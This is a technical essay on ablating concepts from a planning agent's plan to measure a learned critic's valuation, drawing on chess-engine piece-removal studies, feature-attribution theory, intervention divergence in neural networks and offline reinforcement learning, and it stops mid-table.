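# Removing a concept from a plan to measure its value: how the edited plan misleads the critic, and what can be done

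## What a critic scores, and what removing a concept is meant to show

Many planning agents, natural and artificial, combine two learned parts, a world model and a critic. The world model holds what the agent has learned about how the world is and what leads to what, and the agent uses it to describe possible plans. The critic gives each description a single number that estimates how well the plan would turn out. The agent keeps the plans with high numbers and drops the rest. A chess engine that judges positions with a neural network is a narrow example, with the rules of the game serving as its world model. There are many other examples in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

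If a critic gives a plan a score of 8, an observer can't tell from that number which part of the plan produced it. The obvious way to find out is to remove one part, score what remains, and credit the part with the difference. Researchers call such a removal an ablation. For example, an investigator might remove a bishop from a chessboard and ask the engine for a new score, or delete one idea from an agent's plan. Subtracting the scores is easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what it means to remove a part.

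### Thoughts, and the part that scores them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the human brain is a planner of this kind. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes the brain as running a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning, which uses a world model to plan.

In Byrnes's account, a "thought generator", roughly the cortex, produces one thought at a time, which can include plans, memories, sights and intentions. Many "thought assessors" then evaluate the thought, each having learned to predict one thing, such as whether something sweet is about to reach the tongue. The critic is the assessor that estimates whether the thought is good or bad all things considered, a quantity Byrnes calls valence. Older, inborn circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem either accepts this estimate or overrides it, for instance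 because the body is in pain. If the final value is positive, the thought stays and may lead to action, but if it is negative, the generator replaces the thought with another.

Byrnes offers this as a personal view and says that neuroscience has no consensus on it. Nobody has yet built an agent designed like the brain. The experiments on removing concepts were mostly done on chess engines, language models and reward models (networks that learn to score text roughly as people would), so we can only infer how their results apply to a brain-like critic.

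A concept is a part of a plan's representation that stands for one thing, such as an object, an attribute or an event. *Valence & Normativity*, an essay that Byrnes partly rewrote in June 2026, describes valence as a function that maps a whole thought to one number and is roughly additive over the thought's pieces. For example, the score for imagining a teddy bear on your bed would be some weighted average of your scores for that bear, for teddy bears in general, for things on your bed and for fuzzy things, with weights that depend on what you are attending to. If someone likes the moon, their critic has learned a rule of thumb that raises the score when the moon concept is active.

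If critics were exactly additive, each concept would contribute the same amount to the score in every plan, and removing one would be fairly straightforward. Byrnes claims only that critics are roughly additive and discusses some difficult cases. A person who loathes an enemy may relish the thought of fighting that enemy, so a disliked concept seems to raise the score. Byrnes's current answer is that the critic's guess is additive, while the relish comes from an inborn override. For "I'm going to avoid traffic", Byrnes suggests that people mostly picture the clear road. Byrnes admits to not having all the details. There is also a risk of defending the additive model too easily, because an analyst who can always replace a troublesome concept with a more specific one ("the enemy as the object of my indignation") can make almost any set of scores add up. The neural-network critics in use today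 also need not be additive.

People want the breakdown because the critic's scores make up a large part of what such an agent wants. Suppose a household robot's critic gives high scores to plans in which its owner ends up pleased. The scores might come from the owner being pleased or from the tidy kitchen that usually goes with it, and the two could lead to very different behaviour once the robot finds a way to get one without the other. An investigator who could see how much each concept contributed to the score would have some warning. Byrnes is wary of relying on such readings because a brain-like agent might have millions of entries in its world model, and they would keep changing as it ran. A developer who kept pausing the agent to re-read them might fall behind a less careful rival.

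### Three meanings of "without"

Write V for the critic. The basic measurement is

V(plan) − V(plan without the concept).

The first term is easy, but the second has no obvious meaning, because a critic accepts only whole plans and cannot be given "this plan, minus the car". Something must fill the gap, even if it is only a row of zeros, and whatever fills it is called the baseline. Using a special marker for "unknown" does not solve the problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) points out that an agent never trained with such a marker cannot be expected to treat it as a sign that something is missing.

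The same gap exists throughout feature attribution, which splits a model's output among its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the choices a method has to make, including what absence means and what to compare against, and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts 26 existing methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the effect. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) combines those options in different ways and tests 80 methods, 68 of them new. "The effect of removing a feature" can therefore mean many different things. When a critic scores a plan, most of the disagreement is over three questions.

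- **The swap question.** How does the critic respond if this one part changes and everything else stays fixed? The answer is V(concept, rest) − V(baseline, rest), where the investigator picks the baseline without regard to the rest of the plan. It may be one fixed value or an average over many.
- **The guessing question.** What score would an observer expect who could not see the concept and had to guess it from the rest? Here the second term is an average of V over the values that the concept tends to take when the rest of the plan looks like this.
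- **The replanning question.** What would the agent's plan be worth if the agent had built it without the concept? Now the rest of the plan may change too.

A day trip shows how these differ. Suppose an agent plans a Sunday at the seaside: drive there, pay for parking, swim, and have lunch on the pier. Its critic is perfectly additive, which is the easiest case. The swim counts for 8, lunch for 3, the drive for −2 because of the traffic, and parking for −1, so the plan scores 8. On all the agent's trips so far, driving and paying for parking have gone together. The only other way to get there is a slow train, which counts for −4. How much does the drive contribute?

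| Question | What the critic scores for comparison | Score | Contribution of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Parking, swim and lunch, with no journey at all | 10 | −2 |
| Guessing | The original plan, since a parking fee implies a car | 8 | 0 |
| Replanning | Train, swim and lunch, with no parking | 7 | +1 |

Each of the three numbers is the correct answer to a different question. The critic does give plans lower scores for driving. An observer who has seen the parking fee learns nothing more from hearing about the car. The agent is better off with the car than without it, so the +1 is the relevant number for deciding whether to take the car away.

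The value a swap gives also depends on the baseline. If the train replaces the drive but the parking fee stays in the plan, the comparison plan scores 6, and the drive is worth +2 instead of −2.

### What each question is good for

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the swap question with the guessing question, which they call "interventional" and "observational", and argue that the choice between them depends on the use. In one of their simulated examples, the two questions give very different answers for the same model. The model adds up three inputs with weights 1, 2 and 3. Each input has an average of 0 and, in this case, a value of 1. Swapping the middle input for its average lowers the output by 2. But if the middle and last inputs have a correlation of 0.9, an observer who sees the last one will guess 0.9 for the middle one, so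 hiding the middle input lowers the expected output by only 0.2.

Chen and colleagues then tried both approaches on practical problems. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features with each method, and reset the top-ranked features to their average values. Following the swap-style ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, because it credits only features that the model uses. The guessing-style ranking did better on a cancer biology problem, where the researchers had constructed a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and wanted to recover those 40. Spreading credit to correlated genes helps with that task. Someone who wants to know what a particular critic responds to is in the same position as the loan applicant, which is a real argument for asking the swap question.

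Neither approach lets the agent act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows what this misses, using a grid of four squares in two rows. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the agent can expect a total of 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper. The best move is north from every square. The critic predicts 8.5 when it doesn't know the agent's position. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. But an agent that couldn't see its row would still go north and collect 8, so the coordinate contributes nothing to the reward the agent actually gets.

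Noughts and crosses gives the opposite result. Perfect play against a perfect opponent always draws, so every prediction is zero and no square on the board gets any credit for it. But if the opponent has two in a row, an agent that cannot see those marks may fail to block and so lose. In these cases, Beechey and colleagues measure the return the agent actually gets when it acts on less information, which is closely related to the replanning question but not quite the same.

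Removing one part at a time has a further weakness, whichever question the investigator asks. In the later paper, Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that turns right at one junction and left at the next, where each road sign shows an arrow and a distance. Either item is enough to identify the junction. If only one is hidden, the right turn stays certain, but if both are hidden, its probability drops to one half. Single removals would therefore give each item a value of zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, and they give the arrow and the distance 0.25 each. They still require a rule for what replaces a missing part, so the same three questions apply to each contribution being averaged.

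### Plans that only an editor can make

A critic's training distribution is the range of plans and situations it was trained on, including how often each came up and which parts tended to occur together. For an agent that learns as it goes, these examples are the thoughts its generator produced and the events that followed. Within this range, an inaccurate score has usually led to a correction, though the critic may still make mistakes.

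A state is off-distribution when it lies outside that range, so training did not determine how the critic should respond to it. Such a state can be made entirely of familiar parts. The seaside agent has encountered both parking fees and swimming, but it has never paid for parking without a car. A second critic that counts −3 for the drive and 0 for parking would give the same score as the first on every trip the agent has taken, and more trips of the same sort would not distinguish them. On the edited plan, which removes the drive but keeps the fee, the first critic gives 10 and the second gives 11. The drive's measured contribution is therefore −2 or −3, depending on how the critic divides the penalty between the drive and parking, which the agent's experience did not determine.

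The replanning question avoids this problem as long as the agent's own generator writes the new plan, and the guessing question avoids it to the extent that the guesses are good. The swap question is the closest to being about what the critic itself responds to, but it has this problem whenever the concept and the rest of the plan depend on each other.

In normal running the problem rarely arises, because the thought generator produces only thoughts that its world model allows. Byrnes's example is that nobody can imagine a static spinning spherical octagon, because the concepts contradict one another. But an investigator who edits the representation directly can switch on "static" and "spinning" together, or delete the drive and keep the parking fee, and the critic will still score the result. Beechey and colleagues, who face the same problem when they hide features from an agent's policy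 (its rule for choosing actions), argue that if the policy is given an undefined state, the resulting changes can't be interpreted.

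## A worked case: removing pieces from a chess position

Chess players have long tried to understand a position by imagining it without one of its pieces. A chess engine can put a number on the exercise, so chess shows the whole measurement at work on a real evaluator. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece x in a position P as

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is the engine's evaluation. Engines usually give it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and positive numbers favour White. The engine Stockfish has had the same calculation built into its "eval" command since 2021, when Sobczyk (2021), in *Change trace with NNUE eval support*, described the method as "remove-piece, evaluate, put-piece". Everything else stays where it was, so this is the swap question, with an empty square as the baseline.

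An empty square is an unusually good baseline. Every position has many empty squares, and captures create more as the game goes on, so a board with a bishop removed will often look like one that could have come from play.

### Two rooks against a queen

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, works through a small endgame. White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen on c6, and only the kings are there besides. It is White's move. Spinnato had Stockfish score the position and every version of it with some of the three pieces missing, then converted each score s, in centipawns, to a winning chance for White with a formula used by the chess site Lichess:

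p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 s)).

A score of 0 becomes 50%, which can mean a dead draw as well as an even fight.

| Pieces left besides the kings | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 50% |
| e4 rook and the queen | 27.7% |
| e3 rook and the queen | 28.3% |
| Queen only | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| e4 rook only | 98.3% |
| e3 rook only | 98% |
| None | 50% |

White loses 22.3 points if the e3 rook is removed and 21.7 if the e4 rook is removed. Those losses add up to 44.0, but White loses 48.3 if both rooks are removed. The e4 rook is therefore worth 21.7 points while the e3 rook is on the board and 26.0 once the e3 rook is gone.

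The size of the 4.3-point gap depends on the scale. Inverting the formula gives losses of about 261 and 253 centipawns for the single removals, or 514 together, and about 1,103 for the double removal. The joint loss is therefore a tenth larger than the sum of the single losses in winning chances, but more than twice as large in centipawns. Winning chances flatten out near 0% and 100%, so losing more centipawns in a nearly lost position barely lowers them. The same would happen with any critic whose scores flatten at the extremes, so a claim that two concepts interact needs to specify the unit.

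These scores are also approximate, because Spinnato allowed the engine only a tenth of a second for each edited board. In chess theory, queen against rook is a win for the queen in most positions, so 27.7% and 28.3% probably overstate White's chances.

Spinnato's own method uses all eight boards, not just those with a single removal, to compute Shapley values, which average each part's effect over every order of adding the parts. Each rook gets +28 points and the queen −56. These values now add up to the difference between the full position and the bare kings, which is zero, but they are less about the position on the board. Part of each rook's 28 points comes from adding it to a board with only the kings, where it is worth about 48. Spinnato warns that such a value does not predict what would happen if the piece were removed. In another example, White is completely lost, and one of White's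 own pawns counts against White because it blocks White from giving mate on several edited boards.

The number of boards also doubles with each extra piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, where the computation takes around five minutes on a laptop.

The values also depend as much on the evaluator as on the position. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela, an engine built around a larger neural network, on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines preferred White. A white rook had clearly more weight than the black queen in Stockfish's scores, but about the same weight in Leela's.

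### Boards that no engine can score

Engines cannot evaluate a position without a king, so both Spinnato and Tang and colleagues never remove the kings. The method therefore cannot measure the value of the piece on which the game depends. Spinnato shows a position from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov where the best move is a king move, but the method cannot credit the king for it.

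Other removals break the rules less obviously. Players may not leave their own king open to capture, so the side that has just moved can never be in check. Removing a piece that shields its king therefore makes the position illegal if it is the opponent's turn. In Spinnato's endgame, the e4 rook shields White's king from Black's queen. Removing it leaves a legal position only because it is White's move, so White can get out of check.

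When the engine rejects a board, Spinnato gives the move to the other side and, if that doesn't help, assigns the board a value of 50%. An extra move can decide a chess game, so the first repair mixes the value of the piece with the value of a turn. The second makes the credit depend on how good the original position was. If that position was valued at 95% for White, the default would give the removed piece 45 points of credit, whether it was a queen or a pawn. Averaging over many boards reduces this error, but a result from a single removal contains all of it.

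Tang and colleagues drop these cases instead. They could not compute about 1% of their values, including some that failed because Stockfish behaves unpredictably when it runs on many processor cores. Dropping cases seems better than inventing values for them, but the dropped pieces are not a random sample. In their example, from the 2023 world championship tiebreak, Ding Liren put a rook on g6, between White's queen and Black's king. Without the rook, the king would be open to capture with White to move, so the rook gets no value even though it was protecting the king. They did not investigate whether these gaps bias their data.

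### Twelve million removals at a time

*PAWN* has two datasets of about 12 million piece values each, one from Magnus Carlsen's games and one from grandmaster games played in 2023. With a pawn set to 1, the typical knight in the second dataset is worth 3.29, the bishop 3.54, the rook 3.77 and the queen 5.14. Beginners learn 3, 3, 5 and 9. The knight and bishop values are about right, but the rook and queen values look far too low.

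Tang and colleagues again suspect that the scale explains the low figure for queens. According to Stockfish's documentation, its scores are now tied to the probability of winning, with an advantage of 1.0 meaning a 50% chance of a win. A player who has lost a knight is usually losing already, so losing a queen instead cannot make the score proportionally worse. This hypothesis fits the two-rook endgame and doesn't depend on the boards being strange. The low figure may accurately reflect how Stockfish scores positions.

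A piece's value also varies a good deal with the rest of the position. Tang and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of removing a piece. On the 2023 games, the best network given only the piece's type, colour and square was off by 78 centipawns on average, while a network also given the whole board was off by 65.

In the Carlsen dataset, 187,354 values, or about 1.6%, are more than five times the piece's standard worth. Some of these extreme values have more ordinary explanations than artifacts of the editing. All but 931 belong to pawns, for which the threshold is 500 centipawns, and the typical pawn in the other dataset is worth about 150. A pawn that keeps an attack away from its king, or is about to become a queen, could easily be worth more than 500. An extreme value can also have the right direction but an arbitrary size, because engines often represent a forced mate by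 some very large constant, as Spinnato notes.

*The REAL value of chess pieces*, an article by the developer of a browser extension for Lichess, uses the same removal method and has examples of both sorts. Some pieces get values close to 100 pawns because mate would be unavoidable without them. One pawn's negative value looks like a mistake but is correct. The score is +10 with the pawn on the board, and best play leads to a draw without it. The developer calls the value of the bishop next to it nonsensical, because removing the bishop leaves an invalid position. Tang and colleagues do not sort their extreme values in this way. They tried capping them, found that this barely improved their predictions, and kept them. Searching a sample of the positions more deeply would give some idea of how many of these values are accurate.

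### A static score and a score backed by search

The E in the formula can be either a static score or a searched score. A static score comes from one pass of the evaluator over the board. A searched score comes from trying out sequences of moves, giving static scores to the positions at the ends, and working backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Spinnato used searched scores, as did Tang and colleagues, who searched to a nominal depth of 20 half-moves. Stockfish's built-in piece values are static. They come from a small network that, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, was trained on evaluations made at moderate search depth, so a static score is roughly an estimate of what a search would find.

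Search matters a lot for edited boards because the rules determine which moves are legal and when a king is mated, even in a position the engine has never met. If removing a pawn allows a mate in three, a search can find it even when the network's score for the edited board is absurd. This protection is only partial, since the network still scores the positions at the ends of the lines, and those also lack the removed piece. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, warn that an engine whose network learned only from positions with equal material would give away two rooks for nothing and still score the game as level. They worked on Chinese chess, and recommend that at least 40% of the training positions have a material imbalance.

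Most critics have nothing like this to use as a backup. A planning agent can run a plan forward in its world model, but that model is also learned, and it may be no more accurate than the critic on a plan that includes a parking fee but no car.

Sobczyk's note prints an example board that shows what can happen when a static score is used alone. It is Black's move, and a black pawn on h4 stands between Black's rook and White's king. Removing the pawn would let Black capture the king, which cannot happen in chess. The routine scores the board anyway and gives the pawn a value of +1.17, as if this black pawn helped White by more than a pawn's worth. That is plausible, since the pawn shelters White's king. But the edited board has no correct evaluation to compare the score with, and nothing in the printout distinguishes this value from the others.

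Removing Black's bishop on e8 causes a different problem. The new board is legal, but Black is now in check, and the bishop's measured value is 1.62 pawns, compared with 3.32 for Black's other bishop. The ordinary evaluation function in Stockfish's 2025 source code requires that the side to move not be in check, and the eval command does not score a position that breaks this rule if a user enters it directly. The piece-value routine in Stockfish's 2026 code bypasses the rule by passing the edited board directly to the network for every piece except the kings, which it skips.

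The rule reflects how these networks learn. In the forum thread *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, a developer of Stockfish's training code describes a rough test for "quiet" positions, which checks whether the king is in check or the best move is a capture. Tan and Watkinson Medina likewise remove every position with a check, as well as those where a short search changes the score sharply, because such positions ruin the training. Removing a piece can easily make a quiet position noisy. If the piece was defending another, the best move on the edited board may well be a capture, and the static network has trained on few or no positions like that. A search would play the capture and score what follows.

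Odd-looking values alone don't identify these cases. Sobczyk's printout also has White's queen at 12.4 pawns and Black's at 5.04, barely more than Black's knight at 4.82. In the 2021 forum thread *stockfish evaluates knight as more than rook*, the chess programmer Daniel Shawul argues that network evaluations are highly non-linear anyway, and that it is a mistake to expect piece values to dominate and add up.

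No published study seems to have scored the same boards both ways after removing pieces. The nearest is a test with extra pieces. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) deleted every position with, for example, a third white queen from their training data, then trained a network to choose moves without search. On ordinary positions, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice at depth 20 in 56.3% of cases. This fell to 30.5% on real boards with too many pieces of one kind, and to 2.0% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, though 90.2% of its moves on the artificial boards were still legal.

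Some of that drop occurs because unfamiliar boards often have many good moves, so a sound choice can differ from Stockfish's. On puzzles with a single right answer, the network found the first move in 70.5% of the familiar cases and 67.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Mild unfamiliarity therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on these puzzles, but the test measured the choice of moves, and a network can rank moves well even when its scores are inaccurate. The direct comparison would be fairly easy to run, since Stockfish can produce both kinds of score and Tang and colleagues have published their nearly 24 million searched values.

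## Why a critic's score for an incoherent plan can mislead

Unlike a chess engine, an agent planning an evening out has no rulebook to check an edited plan against. Its critic's score for such a plan depends on what the critic learned in training, which can be very little, as a small example shows.

### The restaurant example

Suppose a plan can include only two concepts, eating at a restaurant (A) and paying the bill (B), each set to 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. Half of the training plans include both and half include neither. The critic has learned the scores V(0,0) = 0 and V(1,1) = 6. To find out how much of the 6 comes from paying, an investigator sets B to 0 and scores the plan again.

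Many critics fit the training plans perfectly. Here are five of them:

| Critic | Score for eating without paying | Credit for paying | Credit for eating, if A is removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6B | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3A + 3B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10A − 4B | 10 | −4 | 10 |
| 6AB | 0 | 6 | 6 |

As with the two possible critics for the seaside trip, more plans of the same kinds would not distinguish between the possible critics here. Any critic of the form aA + bB + cAB fits if a + b + c = 6, and its credit for paying is 6 − a, which can be any number. Setting B to another value, such as its average of one half, has the same problem, because the critic was not trained on that plan either.

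Each credit accurately describes the critic that produced it. The critic 10A − 4B really does give the edited plan a score of 10. But the investigator probably wanted to know how the critic values paying in the plans the agent considers, and all five critics give those plans the same scores. The −4 may have no bearing on those plans. It also can't be used to predict what would happen to a diner who walked out without paying, because no training plan covered that.

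The critic that training produces can depend on its starting weights. For example, a critic might be a weighted sum of A and B, trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. A and B are equal in every training plan, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. If A's weight starts out larger than B's by d, the credit for paying after training is 3 − d/2. Starting weights of zero lead to 3A + 3B, and a starting difference of 14 leads to 10A − 4B. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so the credit depends on the random starting weights. A penalty on large weights would pull the two weights together and bring the credit towards 3, but the credit would then reflect the programmer's choice of penalty.

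Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make essentially this argument about text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They object that people take a feature's "importance" to reflect what the model learned from data, when on inputs unlike the training data it depends heavily on the random seed and on design choices. In their example, a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves a mask symbol, which never appeared in that training, so every word's importance depends on a score that the model could not have learned from the data. Earlier critics of ablation had a different complaint, that nobody can tell whether a drop in the output comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the edited input. Hase and colleagues reply that this is not ambiguous for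 a single trained model, because replacing the features caused the change in output.

*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) works through a similar case with a bent line. The output rises with an input X, at one slope when X is negative and another when X is positive. A second input is a flag that is 1 exactly when X is positive, so a positive X with the flag off is impossible. The usual way of computing Shapley values scores that combination anyway, because it fills in hidden inputs from randomly chosen cases. A regression formula and a decision tree can both reproduce the line, but in the impossible cases the formula continues its slopes while the tree goes flat. With slopes of 1 and 2, and X equal to 2, both models predict 4, but Rozenfeld's formulas credit the flag with 0.3 under the regression and 1.2 under the tree. A different tree that never uses the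 flag fits equally well and gives it no credit.

Rozenfeld also looked at about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. The two problem inputs were the driver's age and a score based on past claims, because drivers under 24 rarely have the score typical of older drivers. When Rozenfeld compared drivers only with others of the same age, the credit for the claims score changed a lot, while the credit for most other inputs hardly changed. Some of that change occurs because the same-age comparison measures something different, so the change doesn't reflect the error alone. It does suggest that the error is mostly confined to inputs that depend strongly on each other.

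### How a swap leaves the natural distribution

The restaurant example is a special case of a geometric fact. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies experiments in which researchers overwrite part of a network's internal state and see how the output changes. Such a state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. The paper's simplest proof assumes that the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin.

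The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge, even though each coordinate on its own has a value that occurs naturally.

Grant and colleagues also prove which shapes avoid this. Suppose every swap between two natural states produces another natural state. Given any list of values that each occur in some natural state, we can start from a state with the first value and swap in the others one at a time. Each swap produces another natural state, so the set of natural states must contain every combination of values that occur separately. Such a set is called a Cartesian product. Among convex shapes, meaning those without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify.

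Each concept in the restaurant plans takes both values, 0 and 1, so a Cartesian product would contain four plans. Only two of these occur, and an ablation creates the other two. Swaps are safe when every value of one concept can occur with every value of the others, which is seldom true of the parts of a sensible plan.

The proof shows only that at least one swap leaves the natural distribution. If states are spread evenly over the disc, a random swap between two states lands outside it only about 9% of the time (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²). In the restaurant example, half of all random swaps produce an impossible plan. The problem tends to be worse when the two concepts are more tightly linked.

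To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on language models.

- **Mean-difference patching** takes the average internal state in cases with some property, subtracts the average in cases without it, and adds the difference to a new state.
- **A sparse autoencoder** is a second network that describes an internal state using a few features out of a large set, and then rebuilds the state from that description.
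- **Distributed alignment search** learns a new set of coordinates in which one group carries a chosen variable, and then swaps that group between two cases.

They compared the resulting states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than a baseline distance between two sets of natural states. The autoencoder result is the most striking because they edited no features in that test, and rebuilding the state was enough to shift it.

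Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements do not make the three methods invalid, but they do have some evidence from a small artificial network that divergence matters. Across 30 trained alignments, including some trained with an extra penalty that keeps edited states near natural ones, greater divergence went with lower accuracy on new classes and explained about 73% of the variation in that accuracy. None of these networks was the critic of a planning agent. The geometry applies to any learned function that takes a state as input, but an investigator would have to measure how far a typical edit moves a critic's input.

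### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edit can produce a very strange state without affecting the result. Suppose the next step of a computation multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and an edit adds some vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit changes nothing that follows. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for many purposes. The restaurant critic 6A is an example. A meal without a bill is outside its training, but B has no weight in its formula, so the credit of 0 correctly shows that this critic does not use B.

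Divergence can also be harmless when a later step does use the altered quantity. For example, if the output depends only on whether a number is positive, replacing a large positive value with a small one may create a combination that never occurred in training without changing the output.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it triggers a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive in all natural states but becomes active in an edited state and affects the output. They built a small network to show how this works. It has four inputs and three hidden units, and each unit computes a sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

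- Unit 1: 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: x₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a score above zero means "yes". There are two natural "yes" states and two natural "no" states. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between the two groups, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the "no" states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
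| Natural yes (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural yes (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural no (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural no (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited no (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited no (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits turn a "no" into a "yes", as the researcher hoped, and both produce the same scores as natural "yes" states. But the state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) gets its score entirely from unit 3, which no natural state activates. Someone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced the network's normal way of reaching "yes".

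When Grant and colleagues move that edited state to the nearest mixture of natural "yes" states, the score falls back to 0. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. The mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two "yes" states, and this network scores it as a "no". So a network may not treat an average of real cases as a real case either.

A critic can contain the same sort of pathway. For example, the restaurant critic could be 3A + 3B + k × max(0, A − B). The last term is zero on both kinds of training plan, so the critic fits them perfectly for any k, and gradient descent gets no error signal that would change k. When the investigator deletes the bill, the term equals k, so the edited plan scores 3 + k and the credit for paying is 3 − k.

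A dormant change has no visible effect in the situation tested but would alter the output in another. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third possible answer and an extra input that represents the context. Without the edit, the third answer can win only if the context value is above 1. After the edit, which leaves unit 3 switched on, a value just above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Similarly, an ablation that gives a believable credit in one plan could badly distort the score in another.

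Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. "This critic scores the edited plan at 10" is safe however the critic computed the 10. "This critic counts paying as a cost in the plans it normally scores" requires the critic to use the same computation on the edited plan as on normal plans. "The agent would do better by not paying" requires the score to be accurate as well. Even an edit that doesn't change a layer's output can invalidate a claim about the individual weights in that layer.

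Grant and colleagues use specially designed networks to show that hidden pathways are possible, but how common they are in ordinary networks remains an open question. Liu and Chen (2026) developed a test for these pathways in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. In GPT-2 and Pythia language models, they found almost no successful interventions that relied on individual units being outside their natural range, but they did find candidates in a Qwen model.

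### Actions missing from the data

Reinforcement learning researchers also know this problem, which can make their agents fail even when no one has edited a plan. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything out. Its critic usually scores an action in a given situation, and the critic learns partly from its own estimates. The training target for an action is the immediate reward plus the critic's slightly discounted score for whatever the agent would do next. That next action may not appear anywhere in the data.

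Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They wrote that an estimate may be "arbitrarily bad" without enough similar data nearby. They trained agents on recorded data to control a simulated hopping robot, and these agents did much worse than the ones that had collected the data, even when both learned from the same records at the same time with the same algorithm. When the records came from an expert, the learner soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

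The errors also spread to earlier steps. If the critic overrates a missing action by 10 points and the discount is 0.99, the target for the previous step is 9.9 points too high, even if that step is in the data. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analysed how these errors build up over repeated updates. An ablation does not spread errors this way, since nobody trains the critic on the edited score.

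Several years of work have not removed the problem. *SMAC* (2026) still describes value estimation errors as the main problem offline methods try to overcome. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) traces much of the trouble to the design of the networks. A common type of network becomes roughly linear outside its data, so if scores are rising at the edge of the data, they keep rising beyond it. In tests with critics trained on four standard datasets, the recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is the largest action possible, while the actions the critics scored highest in each situation averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Layer normalisation, a popular stabilising technique, barely changed this.

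The same paper distinguishes gaps between recorded actions from the region beyond all of them, where extrapolation is much harder. Ablations can easily produce plans in that outer region. For example, the unpaid meal (1, 0) is not on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the swapped point (r, r) is outside the disc.

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that if an agent is still learning from the world and its critic overrates an unfamiliar action, the agent will probably try the action, get a worse result than the critic predicted and correct the score. The score for the investigator's edited plan is not corrected this way, because the agent never carries out the plan.

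### Selected errors and unselected ones

A planner makes extrapolation error worse by searching for high scores. Some plans score highly because they are good and others because the critic or the world model is wrong about them, and the search finds both. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, give this as a reason to average over several learned models and, for some tasks, to penalise plans on which the models disagree. The search can also cause errors in the world model before the critic scores the plan. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes optimised action sequences that drive a world model into internal states that were rare or absent in training.

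The critic's errors can be very large. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model and a critic. The paper compared the critic's estimates with the agent's average return over 100 episodes of following its learned policy without planning.

| Task | Dimensions of the action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
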